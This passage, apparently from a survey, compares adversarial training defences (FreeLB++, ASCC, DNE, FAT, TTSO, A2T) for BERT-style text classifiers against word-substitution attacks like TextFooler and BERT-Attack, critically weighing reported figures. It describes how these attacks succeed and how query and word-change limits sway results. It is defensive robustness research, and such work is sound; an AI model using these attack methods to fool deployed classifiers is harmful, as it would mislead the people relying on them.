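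Fine-tuning often uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. If the selection changed at every step, each step would raise the loss of a slightly different network, so Zhu and colleagues keep the same parts switched off for all K steps. On RTE, a small dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa's median accuracy was 85.6% with ordinary training, 87.1% with FreeLB and 88.1% with FreeLB and fixed dropout. Accuracy varied by more than a point between runs, so the benefit of fixing the dropout is uncertain on this dataset.

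FreeLB, like Miyato and colleagues' method, was meant to improve accuracy. It raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. The FreeLB paper measured robustness only by how much a small shift of the embeddings could raise the loss, and it included no attacks that replace words.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that an adversary who shifts embeddings is strictly stronger than one who edits text, since it can produce vectors that no text produces. This holds only if the allowed shifts are long enough to reach the vectors of the replacement words. Under a tight limit, the embedding adversary can still produce vectors that no text produces, but it can't make an ordinary synonym swap. A swap moves one or a few vectors a long way and leaves the others alone, while a short shift along the gradient usually moves all the vectors a little.

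### FreeLB++: more steps and no limit

Li, Xu and colleagues tested whether the norm limit made these methods less effective as defences. They trained BERT on AG News under different limits and attacked it with TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

| Training method | Norm limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
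| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| PGD | 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Raising the limit from 0.01 to 1 lifted PGD's accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 19.1%, so PGD with the tightest limit offered almost no protection. Removing the limit gave the same figures as a limit of 1, as the inequality above implies when the steps are too few or too short to reach that limit.

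The figure of 45.2% may be a misprint, because the paper also gives an attack success rate of 55.3% for the same model. Together, the two figures imply that the model correctly classified 101% of the unaltered texts (45.2 / 0.447). If the success rate is right, accuracy under attack was about 42.5%, slightly lower than with a limit of 0.1. In either case, nearly all of PGD's gain came as the limit rose from 0.01 to 0.1.

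A larger perturbation region also raised FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler by 15 points, but it did not help under BERT-Attack, where accuracy was highest with the tightest limit on the region.

Li, Xu and colleagues call 0.01 a typical limit on the shift and cite FreeLB. But in that paper, Zhu and colleagues list 0.01 for only one of the nine GLUE tasks, and between 0.15 and 0.6 for the other eight. On SST-2, they started from a random shift about 0.35 long and took two steps of 0.1, so the shift could reach at most about 0.55, below the limit of 0.6. Removing the limit in that setting would change nothing unless the search also took more steps.

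FreeLB++, the version that Li, Xu and colleagues propose, has no projection and takes 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. (The paper calls these numbers step sizes, but its plots show that they are step counts.) On AG News, accuracy under attack was highest at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without a perturbation limit, and fell with more steps. Clean accuracy peaked earlier, at five steps. In the paper's main comparison of defences, FreeLB++ kept 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, compared with 31.6% for FreeLB.

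They suggest that adversarial training explores the space around each text. With few steps, training covers only a small region, and a strong attack can find inputs outside it. With too many, the shifted embeddings no longer resemble the original text, and the classifier learns from examples unlike any input it will receive. They call this only a possible explanation. It fits the rise and fall of accuracy with the number of steps, but they did not measure whether the longer shifts came any closer to the vectors of the attacks' substitute words.

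### Keeping the shift among the synonyms

A shift with only a length limit can go in any direction, including directions in which no synonym lies. Two methods use a synonym set to choose the region instead. They confine each word's vector to the convex hull of the word and its synonyms, which is the smallest region that contains all their vectors and every straight line between its own points. Every point in the hull is a weighted average,

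v̂ = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, with wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1,

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the vectors of the word and its synonyms.

Suppose that "film" has the vector (1, 1) and two synonyms, "movie" at (3, 1) and "picture" at (1, 5). With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixture is

0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.3 × (3, 1) + 0.2 × (1, 5) = (1.6, 1.8).

The possible mixtures fill the triangle between the three words, which has an area of 4. The smallest upright rectangle around the triangle has an area of 8. A circle centered on "film" must have a radius of at least 4 to include "picture", which gives it an area of at least about 50. Most of that circle is far from all three words, and a classifier that has to give the same answer throughout it may lose distinctions it needs. These differences in size grow with the number of dimensions, and real embeddings have hundreds.

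#### ASCC

ASCC, or adversarial sparse convex combination, comes from Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. It searches for the weights that raise the loss most. Instead of changing the weights directly, it changes unrestricted scores ŵⱼ and converts them with

wⱼ = exp(ŵⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ŵₖ).

The weights are then always positive and add up to 1, so the search can follow the gradient without leaving the hull and needs no projection.

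Most points inside the hull still belong to no word. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty from the loss during the search, proportional to the entropy of the weights:

H(w) = −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ.

The entropy is 1.10 for three equal weights but 0.11 for weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which give almost exactly the vector of one word. Penalizing entropy therefore pushes the search towards the corners, where the real words are.

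Dong and colleagues varied the weight of this penalty for a convolutional network on IMDB. Accuracy under PWWS was 61.6% without the penalty and 75.7% with the weight they chose for their main tests. Accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 75.1% to 78.2%. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the gains for a simpler network were only 1.4 and 2.9 points. Perturbations close to real words therefore gave noticeably better protection than arbitrary mixtures of the same words, at least on the long IMDB reviews.

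They also compared regions of different shapes, using a recurrent network on IMDB. Under the genetic attack, accuracy was 1.0% after ordinary training, 20.1% with a ball around each word, 64.7% with a box around the synonyms and 79.0% with ASCC. These differences are not due to shape alone. The box method trains on calculated bounds instead of individual perturbations, and the ball's radius was at most 1, which may have been too small. The attack also chose from the same synonym set as ASCC.

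ASCC changes the embeddings of all the synonyms together, because each contributes to the mixture and so receives a share of the gradient. To test the effect, Dong and colleagues froze the embeddings from an ASCC model and trained a new recurrent network on them in the ordinary way. It kept 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for a network on standard embeddings, so much of the protection was in the word vectors. On BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under the same attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but clean accuracy fell by almost 15 points.

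#### DNE

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (DNE), start from random mixtures of the vectors for a word and its synonyms. DNE draws the mixture weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive and add up to 1. One of the distribution's parameters controls how even the weights are, from a single word getting all the weight, which amounts to an ordinary synonym swap, to a plain average of all the vectors.

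When DNE classifies a new text, it makes several copies, again replaces every embedding with a random mixture of the word and its synonyms, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones. If an attacker has already replaced "film" with "movie", however, DNE mixes in the synonyms of "movie", some of which may not be synonyms of "film". Zhou and colleagues therefore include synonyms of synonyms during training, but give them less than half the expected weight of direct synonyms because the larger region of possible mixtures slightly lowers clean accuracy.

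After drawing a random mixture, DNE also moves the mixture's weights several steps in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on every point along the way. As in ASCC, the vectors of all the words in a mixture change together. Zhou and colleagues argue that this joint update is the main reason for DNE's robustness, since training on single replacements updates one synonym at a time and distorts the distances between synonyms. Dong and colleagues object that DNE's search does not constrain the mixture to stay close to a real word, even if it started near one.

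Both methods need a set of synonyms, and Li, Xu and colleagues found that both lose much of their protection when the attacker uses a different set.

### FAT: one step and a memory of the last epoch

Fast adversarial training (FAT) returns to perturbing word vectors without using synonyms. Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, call a defence synonym-unaware if it uses neither the attacker's word lists nor any other linguistic resource beyond the training data. Defenders usually have to work without the attacker's lists, because attackers choose their own source of replacement words.

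Yang and colleagues used samples of 1,000 IMDB reviews to compare the shift from a single gradient step with the shift from several steps. More than 90% of the numbers in the two shifts had the same sign, whereas about half would agree by chance. They also compared the shifts for the same review in successive epochs of training and found that 77% to 97% of the signs agreed. Repeated steps therefore seemed mostly redundant, and the previous epoch's shift seemed a good starting point. However, sign agreement doesn't measure how close the numbers are in size, so the shifts may differ more than these percentages suggest.

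FAT stores the last shift δ′ for each training text. In the next epoch, it builds a starting shift δ₀ with the same signs as δ′ and small random sizes, then takes one step:

δ = δ₀ + ε g(δ₀) / ‖g(δ₀)‖₂.

For example, if δ′ was (0.05, −0.12), the new start has a positive first number and a negative second one. FAT has no projection step. Yang and colleagues set ε, here the step size, to 0.2.

FAT needs two backward passes per text in each epoch, one for the shift and one for the parameters. PGD with five steps needs six. Thirty epochs of FAT therefore take as many passes as ten epochs of PGD, and Yang and colleagues compared the two on that basis. They attacked 800 test texts from each of four datasets, including QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences, and DBpedia, which contains Wikipedia descriptions in 14 categories. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler. Flooding-X keeps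 the training loss from reaching zero and uses no perturbations.

| Training method | IMDB | AG News | QNLI | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.5% | 20.5% | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| PGD | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% | 66.5% |
| Flooding-X | 40.5% | 42.4% | 27.9% | 28.6% |
| FAT with a random start | 67.3% | 60.8% | 44.8% | 90.8% |
| FAT | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% | 92.0% |

Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning or rose slightly. Most of FAT's advantage came from longer training. After ten epochs, it kept only 37.8% accuracy on IMDB and 37.1% on AG News, less than Flooding-X. Yang and colleagues also trained PGD for 30 epochs on IMDB. It slightly outperformed FAT with a random start and came close to full FAT, but took about three times as long. Clean accuracy levels off after a few epochs while robustness is still rising, so researchers who stop at that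 point may underrate these methods. The paper doesn't report results for 30 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, which would have shown how much training longer helps without perturbations.

FAT's lead over other defences is also less certain than the table suggests. Yang and colleagues copied the first three rows for IMDB, AG News and QNLI from an earlier paper. With BERT on IMDB, FAT led the best competitor by 30 points. When Yang's team trained every method themselves, using RoBERTa on the same dataset, the lead was 7.6 points. FAT kept 74.4% accuracy under TextFooler, and the best competitor, TAVAT, which also perturbs embeddings, kept 66.8%.

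Reusing the previous epoch's signs added 1.2 to 3.5 points under TextFooler. With samples of 800 texts, each of these gains could be due to chance, although reuse did better in all four comparisons. Under the two other attacks in the main tests, FAT did slightly better on AG News with a random start than with reused signs.

FAT's results complicate the explanation that Li, Xu and colleagues gave for FreeLB++. FAT shifts the embeddings of a whole text by little more than 0.2, and step sizes from 0.1 to 0.4 worked about equally well. Larger steps lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. A moderate shift is evidently enough if training lasts long enough, so the search region doesn't have to be very large. This agrees with the earlier finding that PGD gained little once the limit exceeded 0.1.

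Yang and colleagues also compared FAT, which trains on vectors that belong to no word, with ASCC, which trains on mixtures of real synonyms. They gave both methods equal training time, using RoBERTa on IMDB. After about five hours, accuracy under TextFooler was 30.9% with FAT and 2.3% with ASCC. After about ten hours, it was 74.4% with FAT and 51.9% with ASCC.

FAT helped less against two other attacks on BERT. Under GBDA, which has access to the classifier's gradients, BERT trained with FAT had 46.8% accuracy on IMDB and 26.5% on AG News, compared with 0.4% on both after ordinary fine-tuning. Under MAYA, which rephrases whole sentences as well as replacing words, it had 8.8% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 4.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

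## How much does it help against word substitution?

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier harder to attack with word replacements, but the measured gain in accuracy under attack has ranged from none in one early experiment to about 60 points in a later one. The gain depends partly on the training method, but it also depends heavily on the length of the texts and the limits on the attacker.

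### The first retraining experiments

In the first attempt, Alzantot and colleagues used their genetic attack to alter 1,000 reviews from the IMDB training set, added them to the 25,000 originals, and trained a recurrent network from scratch. The new network classified almost all of the altered reviews correctly but was no more robust on test reviews. The researchers took this as a sign that the attack changes reviews in such diverse ways that a network can learn 1,000 altered reviews and still fail on others.

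A year later, Ren and colleagues reported a better result. They added up to 4,000 reviews altered by PWWS to the training set of a convolutional network, and its accuracy on altered reviews kept rising as they added more. They don't state whether they generated the test examples against the retrained network or the original one. This matters because a retrained network can classify old adversarial examples correctly and still be easy to fool with new ones.

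Jin and colleagues collected the TextFooler examples that had fooled BERT on its training texts, added them to the training set, retrained BERT, and attacked it again. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on one-line film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on the sentence pairs of SNLI. TextFooler also had to replace more words, 21.0% of each review instead of 16.7%. A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the small gain. TextFooler overturned 87% of BERT's correct answers on test reviews, and if it did about as well on the 9,000 training reviews, it supplied several thousand examples.

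The choice of attack used to generate the training examples may also matter. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) describes MHA, an attack designed to produce more fluent text than the genetic attack. On IMDB, retraining on examples from the genetic attack did not stop MHA, but retraining on MHA's examples made the genetic attack less successful.

### Eleven defences under the same conditions

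These experiments used different classifiers, attacks and numbers of examples, so they can't show which method works best. Li, Xu and colleagues removed most of these differences in 2021. They trained BERT with eleven defences and attacked each version with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, using 1,000 test texts each from AG News and IMDB. All the attacks followed the limits on similarity, synonyms, changed words and queries described earlier. The attacks were still strong under these limits. For example, allowing more than 50 synonyms per word hardly lowered BERT's accuracy any further.

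The table gives accuracy under attack for ordinary fine-tuning and five of the defences. SAFER and RanMASK classify many altered copies of each text and average the scores, instead of searching for harmful perturbations. SAFER swaps in random synonyms, and RanMASK hides random words.

| Training method | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: TextBugger | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: TextBugger | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
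|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |

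FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy in five of the six columns. TextFooler lowered the accuracy of ordinary BERT by 75 points on AG News and 82 points on IMDB. With FreeLB++, the drops were 44 and 48 points, about two fifths smaller. The attack also needed more queries per text, 419 instead of 317 on AG News and 1,026 instead of 488 on IMDB. But TextFooler still overturned 46% of the correct answers on AG News and 51% on IMDB.

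Augmentation did well on AG News, where it doubled accuracy under TextFooler and beat FreeLB. But it had an advantage, because the defender must choose an attack in advance to generate the examples, and methods that perturb embeddings don't need one. Augmentation was much weaker on IMDB, where it raised accuracy under BERT-Attack from 5.8% to only 7.4%, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 texts. MixADA, which blends the examples, did no better at 7.6%, while FreeLB reached 21.7%.

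FreeLB++ did less well under BERT-Attack on AG News, where it kept 41.8% accuracy, compared with 43.9% for FreeLB. That gap could be chance, but RanMASK's lead of almost eight points over FreeLB++ is too large to be, and six of the other ten defences scored higher than FreeLB++ in this test. On IMDB, FreeLB++ raised accuracy under the same attack from 5.8% to 39.9%, slightly more than any other defence, so it probably doesn't have a general problem with replacements that come from BERT instead of a table of embeddings. Li, Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two datasets.

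### Long texts

Nearly every defence in the comparison did worse on IMDB than on AG News. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the reviews are longer, 208 words on average compared with 44, which gives the attacker more combinations to try, and only one has to work. Their limits allow an attack to change 30% of a news item but only 10% of a review, which still comes to 20 words in an average review, compared with 13 in an average news item. There are about 4 × 10^27 ways to choose 20 words out of 208, and about 5 × 10^10 ways to choose 13 out of 44, without counting the choice of synonyms.

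Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, found a similar pattern on four datasets. They trained BERT on the original texts and on versions with words replaced, generating new replacements for every batch. Their attack computes which direction the vector for the whole text must move to raise the loss. It then picks an influential word and the replacement that moves the vector furthest in that direction. The attack is fast enough to run during training because it can process many texts in parallel. The table gives TextFooler's success rate before and after this training.

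| Dataset | Average length in words | Task | Success rate: ordinary fine-tuning | Success rate: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 44 | Topic | 87.6% | 25.1% |
| DBpedia | 67 | Topic | 79.3% | 16.5% |
| Yelp | 177 | Sentiment | 94.3% | 52.4% |
| IMDB | 292 | Sentiment | 99.0% | 75.3% |

Accuracy under attack, calculated from the formula that links the three measures, rose from about 12% to 71% on AG News but only from 1% to 23% on IMDB.

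Meng and colleagues also measured the distance between BERT's vectors for an original text and for an altered version that had fooled the ordinary classifier. Adversarial training reduced the average distance from 2.4 to 0.7 on AG News and from 3.0 to 0.6 on IMDB. The classifier had therefore learned to treat these altered texts much like their originals. But TextFooler still found new replacements that fooled the adversarially trained classifier on three quarters of the IMDB reviews. This fits the explanation that a long review leaves the attacker many other options.

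The datasets differ in task as well as length, since the two with short texts are about topics and the two with long texts are about sentiment. A news item about football contains many words that point to sport, while the verdict in a review may depend on a few adjectives. Ivgi and Berant's experiments separate length from task better, because SST-2 and IMDB both consist of film reviews. With the same replacement rules, an ordinary BERT kept about twice as much accuracy under attack on the short sentences of SST-2 as on the long reviews of IMDB.

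Length also matters less when the attacker can change any number of words. In the original TextFooler tests by Jin and colleagues, BERT's accuracy under attack was 11.5% on film reviews of about 20 words and 13.6% on IMDB. It was highest, at 19.3%, on real and fake news articles averaging 885 words. Jin and colleagues could easily make the classifier label a real article as fake, but found the reverse much harder.

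### How the attacker's limits affect the gain

An undefended BERT kept 24.5% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB in the figures that Yang, Liu and He (2025) compiled, 10.3% in tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, and about 1% in tests by Meng and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from the attack's settings, which also determine how much accuracy a defence can add.

The number of queries an attack can make has a large effect on its success rate. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack for small query budgets, also tested TextFooler with three budgets. In one set of results, TextFooler's success rate was 26% with the smallest budget, 75% with the next and 96% with the largest. With the smallest budget, a defence could therefore have lowered the success rate by at most 26 points.

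A query limit can also make a defence look better if it falls between the number of queries the attack needs against the ordinary classifier and the number it needs against the defended one. On IMDB, TextFooler used 488 queries per review against ordinary BERT and 1,026 against FreeLB++, so a limit of 700 would interrupt more attacks on FreeLB++ than on BERT. Li, Xu and colleagues set a limit of about 10,400 queries for an average review, so it probably had little effect on their result.

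The limit on changed words has the same effect. After adversarial training by Meng and colleagues, TextFooler's successful attacks on IMDB replaced an average of 12.7% of the words, compared with 6.5% before. Li, Xu and colleagues let attacks change at most 10% of the words. Under that limit, many of the attacks on the trained classifier would count as failures, while most of those on the ordinary one would still succeed, so the same trained classifier would appear considerably more robust.

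Whether a limit on an attack is fair depends on what it excludes. Without its check on sentence similarity, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on one-line reviews to 6.2%, compared with 11.5% with it, but the altered sentences were less similar to the originals. A defence that fails on them may be failing on sentences whose meaning has changed. A limit on queries can't be justified this way, because an altered text can be just as faithful to the original after 5,000 queries as after 500.

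### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin (2025) made the broadest recent comparison in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a larger model that produces embeddings for whole texts. They left out generative models such as Llama 3 because these had lower clean accuracy in preliminary tests. They attacked the full test sets rather than a sample, using TextFooler and TextBugger with the TextAttack library's default settings.

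Four of their six datasets are two-category classification tasks. SST-2 and MR contain single sentences from film reviews. In MRPC, the model must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in SciTail, whether one sentence follows from another. The other two datasets, SIQA and CSQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

Wang and Lin considered only defences that need no synonym set and work with any network. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT perturb embeddings. The others change only how the classifier learns from ordinary texts. Label smoothing, for example, trains it to give the correct label a probability somewhat below 100%.

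TTSO, short for training-time temperature scaling optimisation, changes how the classifier's scores become probabilities during training. It computes

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T),

where zⱼ is the score for category j and T is the temperature, which Wang and Lin set to 10. Suppose that the correct category has a score of 4 and the other a score of 0. At the usual temperature of 1, the correct category gets a probability of 98% and the loss is 0.02. At a temperature of 10 the probability is only 60% and the loss is 0.51, so the classifier continues to learn from a text that ordinary training would treat as almost solved.

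The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler. TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's own variant.

| Training method | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 44.5% |
| PGD | 8.7% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 50.2% |
| FreeLB | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 47.0% |
| TAVAT | 10.7% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 52.2% |
| Flooding-X | 11.6% | 5.4% | 7.5% | 49.6% |
| Label smoothing | 12.3% | 13.6% | 6.3% | 48.0% |
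| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.5% | 11.1% | 6.0% | 50.8% |
| TTSO | 41.6% | 35.3% | 41.6% | 52.0% |
| TTSO++ | 43.3% | 38.1% | 42.5% | 54.5% |

TTSO++ came first on all four datasets, with all four models and under both attacks. Its lead over TTSO is small, and the two methods are almost the same on these tasks. TTSO++ raises the temperature by half the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is at most 0.69 with two categories, so the temperature only varies between 10 and about 10.35. Wang and Lin attribute the success of both methods to better-calibrated confidence, but accuracy under attack would also rise if distorted confidence scores made the attacks fail.

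The three embedding methods raised BERT's accuracy under attack by at most nine or ten points, and they sometimes reduced robustness. On MR, PGD lowered DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 5.4%. They also slowed training. On SST-2, training RoBERTa took 6.3 times as long with PGD as with ordinary fine-tuning, 4.2 times with TAVAT and 2.6 times with FreeLB, compared with 1.1 times with TTSO. The methods differed much less on the common-sense questions. On SIQA, an ordinary RoBERTa had 58.0% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 63.0% for TTSO++ and 62.3% for TAVAT, the two best defences.

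These results may understate how much perturbing embeddings can help, because Wang and Lin trained with only five steps of 0.03 each, at most half as many as FreeLB++ takes. They also fine-tuned for only four epochs and chose the learning rate based on clean accuracy. Fast adversarial training, which uses similarly small shifts, gave much better protection after 30 epochs than after ten, so these methods may work better with longer training.

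The attack settings also differ. TextAttack's default version of TextFooler can change any share of the words, and it skips the sentence check for very short texts, including many film-review sentences. This may explain why FreeLB gained only two or three points with BERT on SST-2 and MR, compared with 12.5 on AG News and 19.1 on IMDB in 2021.

### The 2021 ranking since then

Wang and Lin did not test FreeLB++, augmentation, SAFER or RanMASK in their 2025 benchmark, so it neither confirms nor overturns first place for FreeLB++. Only PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT appear in both comparisons, and the 2025 results do not match their 2021 order well. FreeLB beat PGD in all six tests in 2021. In 2025, with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, it beat PGD in 15 of the 24 comparisons on the classification tasks. TAVAT was about level with FreeLB in 2021, but in 2025 it was the best of the three methods in eight of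 the twelve comparisons against TextFooler.

Newer methods have higher reported accuracy under attack than FreeLB++. On IMDB, fast adversarial training kept 70.8% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 45.3% for FreeLB++ in 2021. But ordinary BERT also scored 14 points higher in the newer evaluation, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Two other papers from 2025 propose competing defences. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* compares its defence with eleven others on BERT, using only the TextFooler attack and 500 IMDB reviews. With so few texts, a lead of a few points could be due to chance. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* tests its method against TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, attacks that date from 2018 or 2019.

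A weakness of most recent comparisons is that they use old attacks. Wang and Lin note that two widely used libraries, TextAttack and OpenAttack, contain no attacks from after 2020. Newer attacks include *LBA* and an evolutionary attack by Singh and colleagues. The evolutionary attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on one-line film reviews from 76.8% to 5.8%, while the older BAE reduced it to 27.6% in the same test. A ranking of defences based on TextFooler may therefore change under the attacks of 2026.

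## Does it protect against word-level attacks left out of training?

Adversarial training usually gives some protection against word-level attacks left out of training, but much less than against the attack used to generate the training examples, and in some tests it gives none.

Testing a classifier only against the attack used in training can't show whether it resists other attacks. A2T, for example, always chooses from the same 20 neighbours of a word, so a classifier trained on its examples repeatedly gets the same substitutes. If the classifier then withstands A2T, it may just have learned those substitutes, and an attacker could take others from WordNet, BERT or any other source. Yoo and Qi call success against the training attack "hardly surprising", and they list five earlier papers that tested retrained classifiers only in this way, including those that introduced TextFooler, PWWS,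 BERT-Attack and PSO.

### Classifiers trained with A2T

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa with A2T on four datasets: IMDB, one-line film reviews, Yelp and the sentence pairs of SNLI. They then attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset with A2T and five attacks left out of training, including A2T-MLM, the variant of A2T that takes its replacements from BERT. The table gives success rates against BERT after ordinary training and after A2T training.

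| Attack | Source of replacements | IMDB | One-line reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (training attack) | Embedding table | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| A2T-MLM | BERT | 76.6% → 61.7% | 37.7% → 33.2% | 47.1% → 42.5% | 77.9% → 76.7% |
| TextFooler | Embedding table | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | BERT | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
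| PWWS | WordNet | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | HowNet | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Every held-out attack became clearly less successful on IMDB, but most of the changes on the other datasets were small. TextFooler's success rate fell by one point on one-line reviews and rose by two on Yelp, and with 1,000 texts either change could be due to chance. RoBERTa also gained most on IMDB, where TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.2% to 82.4%.

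Yoo and Qi report that after training with either A2T or A2T-MLM, the four attacks from earlier papers became less successful "in all but five cases" out of 64 across both models. That count doesn't distinguish a drop of one point from a drop of 27 points. In the 32 cases with A2T training, the median drop was only about 6% of the original success rate.

#### Relative reduction and remaining risk

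The paper expresses each change as a relative reduction:

(success rate before − success rate after) / success rate before.

The relative reduction in attack success rate is (85.0 − 66.0) / 85.0, or 22%, for TextFooler on IMDB, and 62% for PSO. This measures how much the training helped, while the new success rate measures how vulnerable the classifier still is. After A2T training, TextFooler still overturned two thirds of BERT's correct answers on IMDB. By the formula that links the three measures, accuracy under TextFooler rose from about 14% to 32%, so the classifier was still wrong on most of the reviews under attack.

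Training against one attack may protect much less against others. Adversarial training with A2T reduced that attack's success rate by about 70% on both IMDB and SNLI, but it reduced TextFooler's by 22% on IMDB and 5% on SNLI.

PSO's large drop on IMDB may partly reflect the limit of 5,000 queries that Yoo and Qi set for the attacks from earlier papers. PSO needs many queries on a long review. Against ordinary BERT, it succeeded on 82% of one-line reviews but 44% of IMDB reviews, so the limit probably cut many of its searches short. If training made the searches longer, the limit would stop even more of them.

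#### The source of the replacement words

A2T and A2T-MLM differ mainly in where they find replacement words, so comparing them is the clearest test of how much that source matters. After BERT was trained with A2T on IMDB, A2T succeeded on 12.7% of the reviews and A2T-MLM on 61.7%. On SNLI, training with A2T-MLM reduced A2T-MLM's success rate from 77.9% to 37.1%, but A2T's only from 53.3% to 47.2%.

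A2T-MLM training, which uses BERT's replacements, also helped against BAE, which uses BERT too. It gave better protection against BAE than A2T training in seven of eight comparisons. But on Yelp, it made BERT more vulnerable to TextFooler, whose success rate rose from 55.9% to 67.7%. This increase is too large to be due to chance in the choice of texts.

Some of the protection may come from extra training text of any kind. Yoo and Qi also trained classifiers on texts altered by SSMBA, which masks words and has a language model fill them in. SSMBA does not search for versions that raise the classifier's loss. On IMDB, this training lowered A2T-MLM's success rate against BERT to 59.6%, slightly below the 61.7% after A2T training. With RoBERTa, the rates were 57.0% for SSMBA and 69.8% for A2T training. SSMBA was less reliable on one-line reviews, where it raised A2T's success rate against RoBERTa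 from 18.6% to 21.8%. Yoo and Qi did not test SSMBA against TextFooler, BAE, PWWS or PSO.

### Old examples and fresh attacks

Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained BERT on altered texts that had fooled the ordinary BERT. On IMDB, it classified 94% of the TextFooler examples correctly, but new TextFooler attacks against it succeeded 66% of the time. For PWWS, the figures were 89% and 71%.

These results are compatible because TextFooler chose the old replacements to fool the ordinary classifier, while a new run searches for replacements that fool the trained one. To withstand the new run, the trained classifier has to label every version that TextFooler tries correctly.

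Suppose that the classifier answers correctly on any one altered version of a review with a probability of 0.94, independently of the other versions. The probability that it is right about 17 versions in a row is

0.94^17 ≈ 0.35,

so an attacker who tries 17 versions succeeds about 65% of the time. Real versions of the same review aren't independent, since a classifier that handles one will often handle a similar one. But TextFooler can try hundreds of versions of a long review.

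The 94% figure is also compared with a misleading baseline. Ordinary BERT scores 0% on the old examples by definition, because they are the texts that fooled it. A fairer baseline would be a second BERT with the same ordinary training but a different random seed. In the experiment by Si and colleagues described earlier, such a model classified 76.6% of the old TextFooler examples correctly without any defence. Much of the apparent gain over 0% therefore probably doesn't come from the defence, though the gap between 76.6% and 94% doesn't measure the effect of A2T training, because the two experiments may have used different attack settings.

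On one-line reviews, the adversarially trained BERT classified only 58% of the old TextFooler examples correctly, and a new attack succeeded against it 91% of the time.

### When the attacker has different synonyms

SAFER, DNE and ASCC, three of the defences that Li, Xu and colleagues compared in 2021, need a synonym set for training. Earlier papers tested them against attackers that used the same synonyms, which Li, Xu and colleagues consider unrealistic. They tested each method with BERT on AG News, giving the defence first the attacker's synonym set and then a different one.

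| Defence | TextFooler: same synonyms | TextFooler: different synonyms | TextBugger: same synonyms | TextBugger: different synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |

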